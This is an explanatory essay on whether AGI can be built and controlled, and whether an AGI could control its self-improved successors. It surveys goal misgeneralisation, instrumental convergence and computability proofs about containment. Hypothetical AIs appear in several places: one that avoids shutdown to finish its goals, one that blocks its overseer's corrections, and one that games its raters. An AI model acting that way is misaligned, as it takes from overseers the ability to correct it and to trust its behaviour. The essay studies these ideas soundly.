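# Can humans create and control artificial general intelligence, and could AGI control its own self-improvement?

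## What does it mean to create, control or improve an AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, from writing software to running a company. Nobody agrees on whether such a system exists yet. Since the 1960s mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether people could build one and whether they could keep it in hand afterwards. Some of them noticed that the worry about control would not go away if the machine took over the engineering, because an AGI that built something better than itself would then be in much the same position as its own makers. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

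1. People may be unable to build AGI.
2. If they do build it, they may be unable to control it.
3. An AGI that improves itself stands to the improved system as people stand to the AGI.
4. So the AGI may be unable to control the result.

Evidence for premise 1 is not evidence for premise 2, or the reverse. A proof that no machine can match human thought would not be evidence about control, because there would be no AGI to control. Premise 3 assumes, at least for the sake of argument, that an AGI exists, so anyone who holds premise 1 in its strongest form cannot also predict what will happen when an AGI upgrades itself. The conclusion depends only on premises 2 and 3. The economist Joshua Gans stated that part of the argument in a sentence quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020): if control problems exist for humans activating AI, they exist for AIs activating AI as well. In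 *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib uses the same parallel to argue that AI will not want to improve itself.

### AGI and superintelligence

Other definitions of AGI are looser or stricter than the one above. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) requires only human-level performance on "a wide range" of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and gave GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, a score of 57%. "Human level" is itself imprecise, because people differ in ability, schooling and available tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison rather than a definition.

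Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a higher bar in *The Singularity* (2010), defining a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Generality is distinct from level of intelligence, as the journalist George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the type of text-predicting system behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate.

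Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said after the release that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds roughly that a system is general once the range of things people can ask of it becomes open-ended. By that definition, AGI came with the early language models, and Astra easily qualifies. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach holds that real intelligence means learning better than people do from far less reading, a standard that neither Astra nor any other current model meets.

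The answer is less clear under the definition used here. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Whether scores this uneven meet the standard of "nearly all" cognitive work depends on how strictly one interprets "nearly all". One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, which considers only work done at a computer, answers "almost" for a newer model from the developer Anthropic.

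The definition of AGI matters for premise 1. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They weigh evidence in tiers, and according to Johnson's summary for the University of California, frontier models already meet the first two, which are adequate conversation and expert-level problem solving in several fields. If that is the right standard, premise 1 is already false. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks, against several families of definition. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim passed only where the definition measured task performance. He did the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. The claim that AGI can never exist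 also assumes a particular definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes.

An argument can also go wrong by changing definitions halfway. Most of the fears behind premise 2 concern superintelligence, so someone who uses a loose definition to show that AGI is here needs a further argument to show that those fears apply to it.

### Control, alignment and corrigibility

An AI that runs a firm's accounts might pay suppliers, chase debts and file the tax return, while a finance director is accountable for its work.

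The director has *control* if she can set, correct or stop what the AI does, for example by changing its payment rules, reversing an entry or cutting off its access to the bank. The AI is *aligned* with the firm if it has the goals the firm wants it to have, such as keeping accurate books and paying bills on time. It is *corrigible* if it lets her correct it or shut it down.

Any of these can be present without the others. If the AI's real aim is to make the quarter look good, it is misaligned, but the director still has control as long as every payment needs her signature and she reads what she signs. If the AI shares the firm's goals exactly but nobody remembers how to revoke its passwords, it is aligned, but the director has no control over it. An AI could also share the firm's goals but block the director because it judges that she is about to make a mistake, in which case it is aligned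 but not corrigible. Corrigibility is a disposition of the AI, whereas control depends on the whole arrangement, including locks, passwords and the attention of the people in charge.

Writers often blur these terms. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and related problems, ranging from building AIs that "will not do nasty things" to keeping arbitrarily intelligent systems strictly under human control. An aligned AI could meet the first definition without humans controlling it at all. Yampolskiy himself defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and he distinguishes four kinds of control by how far the machine follows direct orders.

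Control over an AGI could be *guaranteed*, meaning that it cannot fail, or *practical*, meaning that the chance of failure is acceptably low. Firms have only practical control over their human accountants, and they manage the remaining risk with audits and insurance. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety amounts to no safety when the possible loss is human extinction. This is an argument about how much risk people should accept, and it does not show that a low risk is unachievable.

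### Where a system's goals come from

Developers train modern language models instead of writing out rules for their behaviour. They start with a neural network, which is a huge set of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. An algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. People then rate samples of the model's answers, a second model is trained on those ratings to predict which answers people will favour, and further training adjusts the first model to score well with the second. Ngo and colleagues describe this process, possibly with other reward signals added, as a way developers might reach AGI. The process selects for behaviour that earned a high score. Developers can inspect every number in the network and still be unable to tell what goal, if any, the numbers encode.

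Training can go wrong in two ways. First, the score may be faulty. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people were training to grab a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping to the people rating it. Second, even when the score is exactly right, the system can learn to pursue something that went along with reward in training but is not what the reward was meant to teach. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

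Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent in video-game mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up any key in sight was nearly always useful. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys were worthless and the detours slowed it down. A 2025 follow-up, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, uses the same game to illustrate the cause. An agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost exactly like one that values only chests when a maze has 3 keys and 10 chests, but the two behave differently when it has 10 keys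 and 3 chests.

Unlike plain incompetence, goal misgeneralisation leaves the agent good at something. Langosco and colleagues define a formal test for the distinction. Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system were pursuing some reward, averaged over the possible rewards. Let D be its probability if the system were an arbitrary policy with no goal, averaged over such policies. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward in the new setting but A is, on average, greater than D.

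The result, from small networks playing an arcade game, shows that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. It doesn't measure how often this happens in large modern systems. In a related experiment, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a level because the coin it was supposed to fetch was always there. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem, but the fix relied on the designers already knowing which two goals the agent might confuse.

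A more capable system might work out what its makers meant without wanting the same thing. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that any level of capability is compatible with any set of goals, good or bad. It is about which systems could exist and does not imply that training picks goals at random, so people who quote it as a forecast overstate it.

*Instrumental convergence* is the companion claim that a few subgoals help with almost any final goal. Salib lists self-preservation, power and resources. If the director switches off the accounting AI, the invoices go unpaid, so an AI that plans well enough towards paying them has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. Words like "reason" and "want" can be metaphors here, since the argument holds as long as the system acts as if it had them. Greater capability also helps with most goals, which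 is why many writers expect an AGI to try to improve itself. But self-improvement may conflict with self-preservation if the improved system is a threat to the original.

### Successors, and Good's proviso

*Self-improvement* means that an AI makes itself more capable or builds a more capable system, whether through new code, new training or more hardware. Its *successor* is the resulting system, which can be either a separate system or a modified version of the original. The process is called *recursive self-improvement* when each improved system carries out the next round.

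It can be unclear who carries out a round of self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes a working group of AI safety specialists that had to ask whether the term "recursive self-improvement" still applies if people do some of the steps, or only supply hardware and approve proposals. In his view, AI already seems to be speeding up a process that still needs people. Who does the steps matters for premise 3, because as long as engineers choose the training data and decide whether to release the new model, controlling it is still their problem, and the older model is one of their tools.

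The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

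Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the passage with its ending in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Many others drop the proviso, as Gizmodo has complained, and both Chalmers and Conitzer end their quotations before it. The omission matters because the proviso states premise 2 as a condition. Good made the happy outcome depend on the machine's cooperation, which is the point in doubt, and did not claim that people would control it.

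Three years earlier, Good (1962) had also touched on the second half of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarking that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That helps only if the enlarged machine keeps its original goals, and Good did not say why it would.

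### What "impossible" can mean

Some things are impossible because they contradict logic. For example, no accounting system can obey both an order to pay an invoice in full today and an order to pay none of it today. Mathematical proofs of impossibility are equally strong, but each depends on its axioms, so a reader has to check whether those axioms describe real machines.

A task can also be free of contradiction but require too much computation to be feasible. One example is checking the accounting AI's response to every possible one-page letter. The method is simple and the number of letters is finite, but a page of 1,000 characters, each drawn from 100 symbols, can be filled in 10^2000 ways, too many for any computer ever to check.

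Finally, a problem may be solvable in principle, but people may never solve it, or may solve it too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, thought the most likely way for control to fail was that a solution exists but nobody finds it in time. He also admitted that when he called something impossible, he meant only that he could see no way to do it. Yampolskiy, however, is trying to show that control is logically impossible. Evidence that safety research is moving slowly supports the claim that nobody will find a solution in time, but not the claim that none exists.

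The claim that AGI cannot be controlled is also ambiguous in scope. It could mean that no possible AGI can be controlled, which a single controllable one would refute, or that at least one possible AGI would escape control, which is far easier to establish. Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, because he reasons that anyone who can control it can control anything simpler. That is true, but failing to control it would not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable, and he grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

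If only some AGI designs can be controlled, a developer could choose one of those. That is less help to a government that has to worry about every developer, since one uncontrolled system might be enough to cause serious harm.

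## Could it be impossible for people to build AGI?

People have argued for the strongest version of premise 1 from mathematical logic, the physics of complex systems and the theory of computation. The arguments are independent, so anyone who thinks AGI can be built has to answer all of them.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a computer can check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

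For a given system F, Gödel built an arithmetical sentence G that in effect asserts "F cannot prove G". Suppose F did prove G. F can check proofs by arithmetic, so it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That amounts to proving that G is false, so F would have proved both G and its negation. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. This is what G asserts, so G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs:

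1. Suppose that a mathematician can prove exactly the same statements about numbers as some program F.
2. F is consistent, so it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can establish something that F cannot, and she is not F.

Since F could be any program, no program matches her.

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows her only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent. Since F is by supposition her own mathematical reasoning, she has to know that her own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made this objection in 1960.

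A mathematician can feel sure that a formal system is consistent and still be wrong. Gottlob Frege spent years on a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. Gödel also showed that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If the mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to such a system, F, then she cannot prove that F is consistent either.

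Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish beyond doubt, not everything they believe. But as Paul Benacerraf had pointed out in 1967, a mathematician could still be a consistent program without knowing which one. Gödel was more careful than Lucas, claiming in a 1951 lecture only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about numbers that no human could ever solve. Nobody has ruled out the second possibility. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a preprint about the limits of language models, accepts that human mathematics has the same blind spots if it can be modelled as a finite formal system, a premise Lucas rejected.

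Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem worked, I doubt it would matter much for AGI. Almost none of the cognitive work people do involves recognising their own Gödel sentences. An AGI also doesn't have to be consistent. Alan Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on how often a fallible machine can guess right.

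### Can anyone model a complex system well enough?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate and defend the argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which reached its second edition in 2025. They are strict materialists, so they don't claim that the mind has a non-physical ingredient. Their argument is about which models people can obtain:

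1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that makes people intelligent.

A complex system, in their sense, is out of equilibrium, depends on context and keeps evolving, so no fixed list of variables describes it permanently. Their formal argument relies mainly on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over all possible histories.

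They borrow an example of a process that lacks this property from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. After two rounds, someone who started with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36. The average is £110.25, a gain of 5% a round, but three of the four outcomes are losses. Over many rounds, nearly every gambler's wealth falls towards zero, while the average across gamblers keeps growing.

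Machine learning assumes that past examples are a guide to future ones. Developers use a system's average error on a sample to estimate its error in use, which is justified if the sample and the examples the system meets in use come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use always differs from the one in training, and a low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error in use.

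But the gambling example is non-ergodic, and a schoolchild can model it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. So non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model, and the argument has to rest on the further claim that real complex systems can't be usefully modelled at all.

Building AGI also doesn't necessarily require modelling a brain. The accounting AI from the previous section can produce correct accounts without reproducing everything that happens in an accountant's head. Step 4 goes from "no program reproduces the whole behaviour of the system" to "no program does the work", which is a different claim. Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as computable partial models that get syntax mostly right, and call them very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. Language and software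 both come from the complex system that supposedly can't be modelled. So people would have to build partial models to find out how much they can do.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the accountant's environment is complex too, so any machine working in it will meet situations unlike its training data, however little it resembles a brain. People can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, which is what Landgrebe and Smith mean by intelligence. I think their argument depends on this point. If people are wholly physical, then some physical mechanism copes with novelty well enough, though without any guarantee of success. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why organisms can have such a mechanism and machines cannot. The lack of a guarantee for machines doesn't explain this, since people have no guarantee either.

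### Is learning to behave like a human too much computation?

Even if a good enough program exists, finding it might take more computation than anyone will ever have. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation and that AGI is possible in principle, but they dispute the claim that machine learning will produce it in practice.

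They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution 𝒟 of situations paired with human behaviours. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

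Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The situation s is described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a human might show in s. If there are 200 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to beat 5% by a margin of ε(n). The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, but its probability of finding one must meet the same weak standard.

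The argument has this form:

1. A problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. So AI-by-Learning is intractable.
4. Building AGI by machine learning requires solving AI-by-Learning, so it is infeasible.

"Intractable" means the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of n. Even when n is only 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The result relies on the standard assumption that problems in a class called NP-hard have no fast solution.

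Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The input is a collection of n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a guarantee that one of the two is true.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. van Rooij and colleagues feed it the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour". They run it many times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it doesn't, there is none. This procedure would be fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

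They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, but the reduction runs it on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Her method could work well on the human data and fail on the strings, which would not contradict Hirahara. The proof works if her method has to succeed on *every* such distribution, but that changes the problem from learning human behaviour to learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this second problem is hard in general.

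Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. No step of the proof changes, so it would also show that training a network to classify those photographs is infeasible, yet researchers did so in 2012. By the same reasoning, it would be infeasible to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than a given level.

A problem can be hard in the worst case but manageable in the cases that occur, as protein folding shows. Predicting how an arbitrary chain of amino acids folds is NP-hard, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction program, does well on natural proteins. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a forum post, attributes this to evolution having kept only a small and very regular set of chains.

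There are two ways to try to rescue the proof. Van Rooij has suggested that the restriction to distributions a computer can sample quickly is significant. Guerzhoy answers that this still lets in plenty of distributions that have nothing to do with people, such as the outputs of a cryptographic scrambling function. The other rescue starts from the observation that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so that human behaviour might contain the hard cases after all. He replies that learning may become easy if the data include the written steps. If they leave out something essential, such as a secret encryption key, learning is impossible but also uninteresting. (A human colleague couldn't predict the encrypted message either.)

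Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A method with the right bias can succeed where a blind search would take far too long, but he accepts that people may never find the right bias for AGI.

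I think his objection defeats the proof as it stands. The theorem also fits existing systems badly. Its standard is only to do slightly better than chance, which language models easily do when they predict the next word a person wrote. van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems fail this standard from tests in which the systems behave unlike people, but a system can make many strange mistakes and still meet it. An AGI also doesn't have to be human-like. An accounting AI that never transposes two digits would be less like a human accountant but better at the job.

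### The brain as an existence proof

People who think AGI is possible usually argue that human brains already have general intelligence, and brains are physical objects. If a computer can simulate any physical process, some computer could do what a brain does.

The last step relies on the *physical Church–Turing thesis*. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) states it as the claim that a physical system can calculate a function only if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can also calculate it. He argues that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer. The thesis is a well-supported belief about physics, not a theorem. Fox also notes that the ordinary computer may need exponentially more time, so a simulation that is possible in principle may take too long to be practical.

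Landgrebe and Smith object that a simulation needs the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle. It is weaker against the existence proof, which requires only that matter can be arranged to do general cognitive work, just as an engineer can learn from birds that flight is possible without measuring every molecule in a wing.

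The existence proof doesn't give engineers a method for building AGI. Evolution produced brains by a search that took billions of years, and its success doesn't show how long a human search will take or how much it will cost. A newborn brain also has inductive bias, in the form of structure that helps it learn from little experience, and engineers might not find an equivalent. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the gap between possibility in principle and in practice with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The brain is therefore evidence against the claim that AGI is impossible in principle, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone will build it.

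### What the machines of late 2026 can do

Fox recalls that prominent computer scientists have often said machines would never do some particular thing, such as invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, and that machines later did it. These failed predictions are a reason to be cautious about new ones, but they can't refute an argument about general intelligence, because each of those feats was narrow.

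Test scores also need caution. Landgrebe and Smith report that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing faults in real software, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to limit models' exposure to the solutions, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test, though the new problems were also longer and harder. Memorised answers raise scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them.

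Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible. But they think machines cannot cope with what their training did not contain. They therefore predict that machines will fail if examiners keep the test material out of training, keep renewing it and make it hard to optimise for.

ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test. A system has to work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, the foundation reported two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both depend on a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation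 uses to compare developers, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

Either figure is hard to reconcile with the prediction that machines fail on new material. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a small game with fixed rules isn't a complex system in their sense. That reply would be consistent, but it would make the prediction much harder to test than it first appears. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses does support their general warning that a score measures the set-up as well as the model.

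Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI later addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. This suggests that very hard mathematics doesn't require whatever Gödel's theorem rules out for machines, though it doesn't refute Lucas and Penrose, who were arguing about what programs can do in principle.

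Both tests consist of fairly self-contained problems. The research organisation METR tries to measure longer work with its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 50% success rate would also be too low for jobs such as accounting.

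These results are behind the dispute over whether Astra is AGI. Huang, Brockman and others who think it is can point to its ability to learn unfamiliar games and solve research-level mathematics. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the test, says it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and The Next Web objected in a headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects the AGI label. I think the scores show great breadth at tasks with a clear right answer, but they don't show how well Astra would do months of ordinary, badly specified work, which the definition used here also requires.

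Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world works or how to plan in it, and he favours systems that learn to predict the world from video and other sensory data. If he is right, AGI may take longer than the scores suggest. But LeCun is trying to build human-level AI another way, so his view doesn't support the claim that people can't build it.

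## Does computability theory show that superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Premise 2 is that people may be unable to control an AGI once they have built it. Some writers make the stronger claim that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible. They base this claim on a 1936 theorem about what one computer program can determine about another.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

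Some programs finish and some run forever. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 forever does not. It is often hard to tell which kind a program is. For example, a program could go through the odd numbers from 3 upwards and stop when it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. Nobody knows whether this program stops, because mathematicians have neither found such an odd number nor proved that none exists. Running it may not help, because a program that is still going after a year might finish the next day.

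The *halting problem* is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly every time. Suppose that one could, and call it Halts. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which reads the code of a program P and uses Halts to check whether P stops when its input is its own code. If Halts predicts that P will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if Halts predicts that P will run forever, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicts it will do. Halts is wrong in this case, so a procedure that is always correct cannot exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halts to a library catalogue that lists which books will get a sequel, and that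 fails when an author looks up her own entry and does the opposite.

A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* if no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved what is now called *Rice's theorem*, which says that every such question about what a program computes is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it ever outputs the letter X.

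Fox emphasises that an algorithm can answer some questions about how a program is built or how it runs. For example, anyone can find out whether a program has more than 100 lines by counting them, or whether it finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input by running it for 1,000 steps.

### A proof that no test for harm is always right

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to AI. They are concerned with *containment*, the part of control that consists in preventing a system from acting on the outside world in ways that harm people. An ideal safeguard would examine each program before it runs and block it if it was going to do harm. Their proof that no such safeguard is right every time goes as follows:

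1. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) always finishes and always determines correctly whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that takes any program T and any input I. It first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction and harms nobody.
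4. So Harm's verdict on HaltHarm reveals whether T stops on I.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof only requires that HaltHarm be a program someone could submit to Harm, so nobody has to run it. The proof also needs only one action that everybody agrees is harmful, not a full definition of harm.

No single procedure, therefore, can correctly judge every combination of program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligence cannot be completely contained, because it could run any program and would have at least one harmful action available to it. An earlier preprint of the same title (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) made the stronger claim that containment itself was impossible "in principle". The published version limits the claim to "total containment" and adds that people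 can at best hope for an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

Other writers accept the strong reading. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses the proof to argue that the containment problem is fundamentally unsolvable, but recommends managing the risk instead. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims to prove from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour, and so be unpredictable.

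### From "no perfect test" to "no containment"

This last claim misapplies undecidability. A question about infinitely many cases can be undecidable, but whether one program stops on one input cannot, since it either does or doesn't. The lack of a general method also doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, notes that the theorem covers only arbitrary programs. Developers can choose which program to build, so they don't have to accept an arbitrary one.

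Suppose the firm from earlier lets an AI decide how much to pay a supplier. The payment program has three lines:

1. Run program T on input I, with no access to the bank.
2. If T finishes and its output is an amount of money, pay the supplier either that amount or £500, whichever is smaller.
3. Stop.

This program can never pay more than £500, because only line 2 pays anything, it pays at most £500, and it runs at most once. If T never finishes, the supplier gets nothing. The proof works whatever T is, even a superintelligence. Yet the general question, "does program X ever pay more than £500?", is undecidable. Replacing line 2 with "pay £501" and repeating the argument about HaltHarm shows why.

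The example also shows that safety doesn't require prediction. In general, nobody can tell whether the payment program will pay anything, because that depends on whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a test for harm has to simulate the program being tested, and Haider includes full predictability in the definition of complete control, but the £500 limit requires neither simulation nor full predictability.

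The ability to run any program doesn't distinguish a superintelligence from a laptop, which can do the same if one ignores its limited memory. HaltHarm is hard to judge because its second instruction makes harm depend on whether T stops, and a designer can leave such an instruction out. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that ordinary software has the same problem. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, but people use their phones every day. Alfonseca's team doubts that a superintelligence would be as safe in practice, but concedes that computability theory "cannot answer this question".

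A cautious safeguard could run only the programs it can prove harmless and refuse all others. As long as its proofs were right, it would never approve a harmful program, though it would refuse many harmless ones. The theorem allows such a safeguard, but Alfonseca and colleagues exclude it by definition. They count a machine as containable only if the control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. By that standard, a superintelligence locked in a vault and switched off would not be contained. Their remark about the error rate needs a similar qualification, because the unavoidable errors can all be refusals of harmless programs.

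A cautious filter might refuse too much to be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for very restricted programs such as train schedulers. People would want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which involve the whole state of the world. A filter might clear a program that adds up invoices but refuse every new medicine, because nobody can prove a medicine harmless to every patient. People under competitive pressure would be tempted to switch such a filter off. This objection is serious, but it is about how useful a safe system would be, which no theorem can settle.

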